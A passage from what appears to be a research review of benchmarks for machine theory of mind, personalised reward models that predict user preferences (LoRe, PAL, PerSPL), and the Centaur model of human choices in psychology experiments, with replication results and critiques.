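|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
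| o3-mini-high | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

AutoToM improved on GPT-4o on every dataset, but its lead over the reasoning models comes mostly from MMToM-QA. On the other four datasets, its average is only 3 points above Gemini's. Its lead over older inverse planners is larger. Two earlier systems that also combined a language model with inverse planning, but used a fixed set of variables, scored 14.5% and 6.5% on Hi-ToM. A set of variables designed for one kind of question can fail badly on another, and AutoToM largely solves this by choosing the variables for each question.

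AutoToM still needs a capable language model. When Zhong and colleagues ran it with the small Qwen model, it scored 56.9% on MMToM-QA, while the same Qwen model scored 83.3% after reinforcement learning on that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also gave AutoToM written descriptions of the food-truck scenes from Baker and colleagues' study. Its inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, close to the hand-written planner's 0.91 and 0.78. For o3-mini-high, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.03.

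### Keeping track of the story

Newer studies suggest that much of the difficulty in these datasets comes from tracking events. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each story into a formal planning language with seven actions, such as moving, opening and telling. An ordinary program then carried out the actions, rejected impossible ones, and recorded where everything was and who had seen or heard what. The language model answered the question from this record. Their system, PDDL-MIND, does no inverse planning.

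Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, kept the inverse planning and added a separate record of what each character had seen, heard and done. Their system, PIP-ToM, uses the record to adjust the probabilities that go into the inference.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.4% |
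| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o, without the hand-written actions | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| PDDL-MIND with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

PDDL-MIND beat AutoToM using the same language model, so careful record-keeping can replace inverse planning on these questions. But PDDL-MIND's seven actions were hand-written to suit this kind of dataset. When the language model had to define the actions itself, AutoToM did better.

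The table shows how much added structure helped models from 2024 and 2025. The newest of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better without added structure, so the advantage may have shrunk.

Liao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of belief patterns. In 50 Hi-ToM scenarios, they independently varied where an object moved and whether the character saw it move. When the character hadn't seen the move, the system without separate records named the character's belief correctly only 22% of the time, although it always gave the object's real location correctly. With the records, it was right 99% of the time. The system had not been trained on these combinations of events, so the result is better evidence that the explicit structure helps than a higher average score would be. The scenarios were simple, though, and stated clearly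 who was present.

### Preferences that the story doesn't state

Many of these stories state what the characters like. To test whether models use this information, Zhong and colleagues made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The edits lowered the OpenToM score from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervised learning. The reinforcement-learning model usually adjusted to a new preference, but it could read that preference in the text and did not have to infer it from behaviour.

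Inferring what a person wants seems to be harder for language models than inferring what the person believes. Some MMToM-QA questions ask what a person believes, and others ask which object the person is looking for, given where they have searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3% of the belief questions correctly but only 51.5% of the goal questions, about the same as guessing between two options. With PDDL-MIND's record of events, it answered 89.0% of the goal questions correctly. The goal questions concern what a person wants on one occasion, not a lasting preference.

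In a similar task, AutoToM had to work out what another agent was doing in a simulated home and help it. The agent was 27.7% faster with AutoToM's help, 6.8% faster with GPT-4o's, and 6.3% faster with a helper that picked a goal at random. But the test had only 20 episodes, and the goals came from four kinds of chore, such as setting the table.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, came closer to testing preferences. An agent walks past a Chinese restaurant, reaches a room from which it can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that it likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o considered 20 possible explanations. When asked directly, it gave this one a probability of 1.2%. When it only estimated how likely each move was under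 each explanation, and the probability was calculated from those estimates with Bayes' rule, the result was 48.4%. If the Japanese restaurant was open, so the agent had turned down a meal there, the probability correctly fell to 0.3%.

This shows that inverse planning can help a language model separate a preference from a belief. But the agent followed a single path, and the test didn't cover what it would do on another day or include agents from populations with different preference distributions. As with the café regulars and the people who like variety, the right forecast for a new agent depends on its population. When a language model supplies the prior, that prior presumably reflects how people behave in the text the model was trained on. None of these studies gave a model past episodes from many agents in an unusual population and then tested it on new members of that population and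 of a more ordinary one, which would show whether it can adjust.

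## Predicting people who were not in the training data

In a simulation, researchers can look up what an agent wants and believes, but with people they can only check whether a model predicts their choices. Some researchers predict which of two AI answers a user will prefer, and others predict what people do in psychology experiments. Both groups have tested their models on people who were not in the training data, but neither has scored predictions of what those people believe.

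### A weighted mix of shared tastes

Chatbot developers often show users two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual rule for turning scores into a prediction is:

P(user prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

A standard reward model has one set of scores for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, gave each user their own scores:

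score for a user = w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + …

All users share the same patterns, each of which is a learned way of scoring answers. Each user has their own weights, which can't be negative and add up to one. Training finds the patterns and the seen users' weights together. For a new user, LoRe keeps the patterns fixed and estimates only the weights, using a few of that user's choices.

For example, suppose one pattern rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. A long answer scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and a short answer scores 0 and 2. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer scores 1.6 for her and the short one 0.4, so she prefers the long one with probability 0.77. Ben is new and has chosen a long answer once. The weights that best fit this choice are 1 and 0, so a single choice produces a confident forecast that he will choose the long answer again,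 with probability 0.88.

LoRe represents each user's preferences separately and uses a fixed rule to turn preferences into choices, in line with the argument for structure. It is less structured than an inverse planner because its training doesn't assign meanings to the patterns and it has no variable for beliefs.

*PAL* (2024) describes an earlier model of the same kind, which represents each user as a mix of a few typical users, called prototypes. It scores an answer by how close it is to the ideal for that mix. The paper acknowledges that the model won't work for people whose tastes lie outside the range of the prototypes.

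### Repeating the comparison

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a record of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. They used 643 people as seen users and another 643 as new users, who supplied an average of 3.87 choices each.

Two later studies repeated the comparison and added their own models. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used a weighted mix, but trained its starting weights so that a small adjustment would suit a new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represented each user's preferences as a range of possibilities, which is wider when the user has made few choices. This addresses the problem with Ben's single choice.

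The table shows the percentage of PRISM choices that each model predicted correctly. The pretrained reward model had learned from none of these users.

| Model | Bose and colleagues: seen | New | Cai and colleagues: seen | New | Lee and colleagues: seen | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Single model for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
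| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| The later study's own model | – | – | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

In the original study, LoRe had no gap and beat the single model by 10 points on new users, while PAL had a gap of nearly 12 points. Neither repeat of the study found anything similar. Cai and colleagues also averaged over 20 random splits, and their single model's accuracy on seen users almost matched the original. But LoRe was 8 points less accurate than in the original and slightly worse than the single model. Results varied by only about a point between splits, so chance can't explain the difference. The cause is unclear, and the original 71% shouldn't be used as evidence for structure until someone reproduces it.

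The two newer models beat the single model by 0.5 to 2.1 points. This gain is small, but it is about as large for new users as for users in the training data.

Nearly all the gaps in the two repeats are below one point, but this isn't very impressive, because seen users in PRISM supply about as few choices as new ones, so a model has little extra information about them. Cai and colleagues note that most of the personalised methods barely improve on the single model, and conclude that these methods have difficulty extracting much about individual users from so little data.

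They also report that their model was right only 38% of the time on the worst-predicted tenth of users, which is below chance. Some of this low accuracy must come from selecting users by their scores, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model fails for people with unusual tastes. If every user had ten test choices and the model were right 65% of the time on everyone, the worst tenth would score about 37% through bad luck alone.

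Lee and colleagues also measured log loss, on seen and new users together. On PRISM, their own model scored 0.635 and the single model scored 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The single model was right 60% of the time, so it must have been too confident when it was wrong. On a harder dataset of summaries, its log loss was 0.757, worse than giving both answers equal probability.

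### More choices from each user

The newest comparison, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses longer histories. It tested several models on real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each user seen in training supplied 25 choices, and each new user supplied 12.

| Model | Seen users | New users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 80.3% | 76.9% | 3.4 points |
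| Single model for everyone | 80.3% | 78.1% | 2.2 points |
| LoRe | 81.3% | 78.4% | 2.9 points |
| PerSPL | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 points |

The pretrained model has the largest gap even though it was trained on neither group, so the new users were probably harder to predict. That could explain all four gaps.

PerSPL beat the single model by 2.9 points on new users, while LoRe beat it by only 0.3. Both represent users as weighted mixes, so PerSPL's lead over LoRe comes from its training rather than from more structure. The training also uses a large pool of unrated answers. PerSPL predicts which of these answers each user would like and trains on its high-confidence predictions. Accuracy varied by two or three points between the five runs, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

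The summaries dataset gives LoRe slightly better support. It has only 40 raters, half of them held out, but each supplied thousands of choices. In the versions by Bose and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, the models received 50 choices from each new user. With 150 training choices per seen user, LoRe beat the single model on new users in all four studies, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The four results are not independent, because the studies used the same small group of raters.

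LoRe also did well on simulated users in its original tests. Bose and colleagues generated 1,000 new users with very diverse preferences and gave LoRe nine choices from each. It scored 93.3%, against 86.4% for the single model. But each simulated user was a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's assumption about how people differ was built into the test. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that LoRe scored slightly lower than the single model on these users, with 88.6% against 90.5%.

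### How much do the people differ?

A personalised model can only help if people disagree. *PAL* shows this by creating artificial disagreement, adding colour filters to pairs of images so that two groups of users wanted different colours. The personalised model predicted 95.2% of choices, and a single model predicted 75.4%. On real ratings of summaries, the personalised model's accuracy on seen raters was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Its accuracy was about the same on new raters, who supplied no choices.

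The paper attributes this to how researchers collect ratings. They often give raters strict instructions about what counts as good, and for the summaries they kept only raters who agreed with them often enough. In the training data of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between AI-generated images, users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person had judged. If two people judged each of these pairs, a perfect single model would match 97.2% of their choices, so personalisation could add at most 2.8 percentage points. The models may therefore have differed little on real ratings because the raters were similar, in which case these results are weak evidence about whether structure would help with people who really differ.

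### Using the context without learning the preference

A model can also predict a user's choices well without inferring what the user prefers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices, which should make the user appear to have the opposite tastes. The swap left 86% of the previously correct predictions unchanged.

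Some predictions should stay the same, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a garbled one. But the models did use the past choices. On one dataset, accuracy on the training data was 48% without those choices and 97% with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. If so, they could fail on a new user in the same way as the café model that recognised people by their door.

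Their alternative adjusts some of the model's weights after each past choice, raising the scores of answers that resemble the chosen one and lowering the scores of answers that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels therefore reverses the adjustment. This method was up to 5.85 points more accurate than the best earlier methods. Like the bottleneck in the campus study, it forces the information about preferences to affect the forecast. But the swap test is the more useful contribution here, because researchers can run it on real people's choices without knowing anyone's true preferences.

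### Centaur

Each of the models above concerns one kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human behaviour across many kinds of psychology experiment. They collected 160 experiments on tasks such as gambling, memory and learning from rewards, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. To build their model, Centaur, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from 2024, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's session so far.

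Centaur has no assigned variables for beliefs or preferences, so it is an unstructured model. Binz and colleagues compared it with models that psychologists had built by hand for particular tasks. Many of these models are structured. For example, a reinforcement-learning model of gambling keeps an estimate of how well each option pays, which works somewhat like a belief, and has a fixed rule for choosing between the options. The comparison tests whether a network trained on data from enough people needs such parts.

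Training used 90% of the participants in each experiment, and the test used the other 10%. Centaur's average log loss on the new participants was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the hand-built models and 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the hand-built models gave 0.57. Among the experiments that had a hand-built model, Centaur did better than that model in all but one.

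Binz and colleagues treated nearly a million test choices as independent, although they came from roughly 6,000 people. Correcting for this would not change the conclusion. Even if each person's choices were all equally easy to predict, the test statistic would fall from 128 to about 10, which is still far larger than chance would produce.

The design cannot measure a generalisation gap, because each participant's whole session was either in training or in the test, leaving no held-out choices by training participants to compare with. The new participants took part in the same experiments as the training participants, so they were new people from a familiar population. Centaur can also adapt to a participant by reading their earlier choices. If a hand-built model uses the same settings for everyone, some of Centaur's lead may come from this adaptation. Re-estimating those settings for each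 participant from the same earlier choices would make the comparison fairer.

### Changed tasks and artificial players

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were absent from training. The table shows log loss.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure: a gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
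| The subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The carpet experiment has the same underlying task as some of the training experiments, so it mainly tests whether Centaur can still predict choices when the story changes. The gambling result is more impressive, because the hand-built model did little better than spreading the probability evenly over the three options, which would score 1.10. But the training data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, so a three-option task falls within the range Centaur was trained on.

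Fine-tuning improved predictions on the logic questions, but the result does not show that Centaur predicts logical reasoning well. The questions came from a law school admission test. If each had five possible answers, as such questions usually do, giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

In another test, Centaur predicted the moves of players in economic games, as human participants had done in an earlier study. It was right 64% of the time when the players were people and 35% when they were artificial agents whose moves had matching overall statistics. Binz and colleagues present this as evidence that Centaur is human-like, since the human participants also predicted people better than artificial agents. The gap is a limitation for predicting unfamiliar agents, because what Centaur learned about how people choose transferred poorly to agents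 that choose by another rule.

### The dispute over Centaur

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They tried three changes to its input on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, or deleted everything except the participant's choices.

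Centaur still beat the hand-built models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it uses more than the sequence of choices. Without the instructions, the text still described the options and the points a participant had won, which may be enough to work out the task. The misleading instruction is also an odd test, because the participants never received it, and a model that obeyed it would have predicted their choices badly.

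The version with only the choices is more damaging because it shows that a pattern in someone's past button presses can be enough to outpredict a theory of how they decide. A model can legitimately use such patterns to predict what a person will do next, but a good score based on them isn't evidence that the model represents what the person wants. Giving the same past choices to a simple model of repetition and alternation would show how much of Centaur's lead depends on habit. Adding the same habit terms to the hand-built models would test whether the theories behind them are wrong or just incomplete.

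Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but object to calling it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. It calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the collected experiments as a resource but disputes Centaur's contribution to theory. These objections don't affect the evidence on new participants, but they matter for predicting what a person would do with different beliefs, since Centaur has no belief to edit.

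Binz and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to them, which is to use Centaur to find better structured models. In one experiment, people chose between two options that several experts had rated. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how people decided, and turned the description into a formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formal model didn't. In these cases, people had picked the option with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. After the researchers revised the formal model to allow for this, it predicted choices as well as Centaur did, with a rule that people could read. So at least in this experiment, the structured model had been less accurate because its rule was wrong, not because it was structured.

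Whalen reported on the news site The Debrief that Binz has also said other researchers need to validate Centaur. The team plans to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people, because most participants so far were educated and from industrialised Western countries. Holding out one of the new populations would be a harder test than holding out 10% of the current participants.

### Testing without known preferences or beliefs

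Suppose Ben is shown two answers and prefers the one that claims a herbal tea cures colds. He may like its reassuring tone, or he may believe the claim. LoRe would treat the choice as a matter of taste in both cases. As with Carla's lunches, it would help to change his beliefs and see whether his choice changes. A researcher could tell Ben that the claim is false and offer him the same two answers again, but none of the accuracies for preference models above come from such a test.

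Repeated questions would also help estimate the accuracy ceiling, which is unknown for real people. Suppose a user chooses their favoured answer on every pair with probability q, independently each time. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If users agreed with themselves 68% of the time, q would be 0.8, and no model could predict more than 80% of their choices. If they agreed with themselves only 54.5% of the time, q would be 0.65, and the models that score about 65% on PRISM would already be at the ceiling. In practice q varies between pairs, and people may remember their first answer, so the estimate would be rough, but it would show whether better models of individual preferences could be much more accurate.
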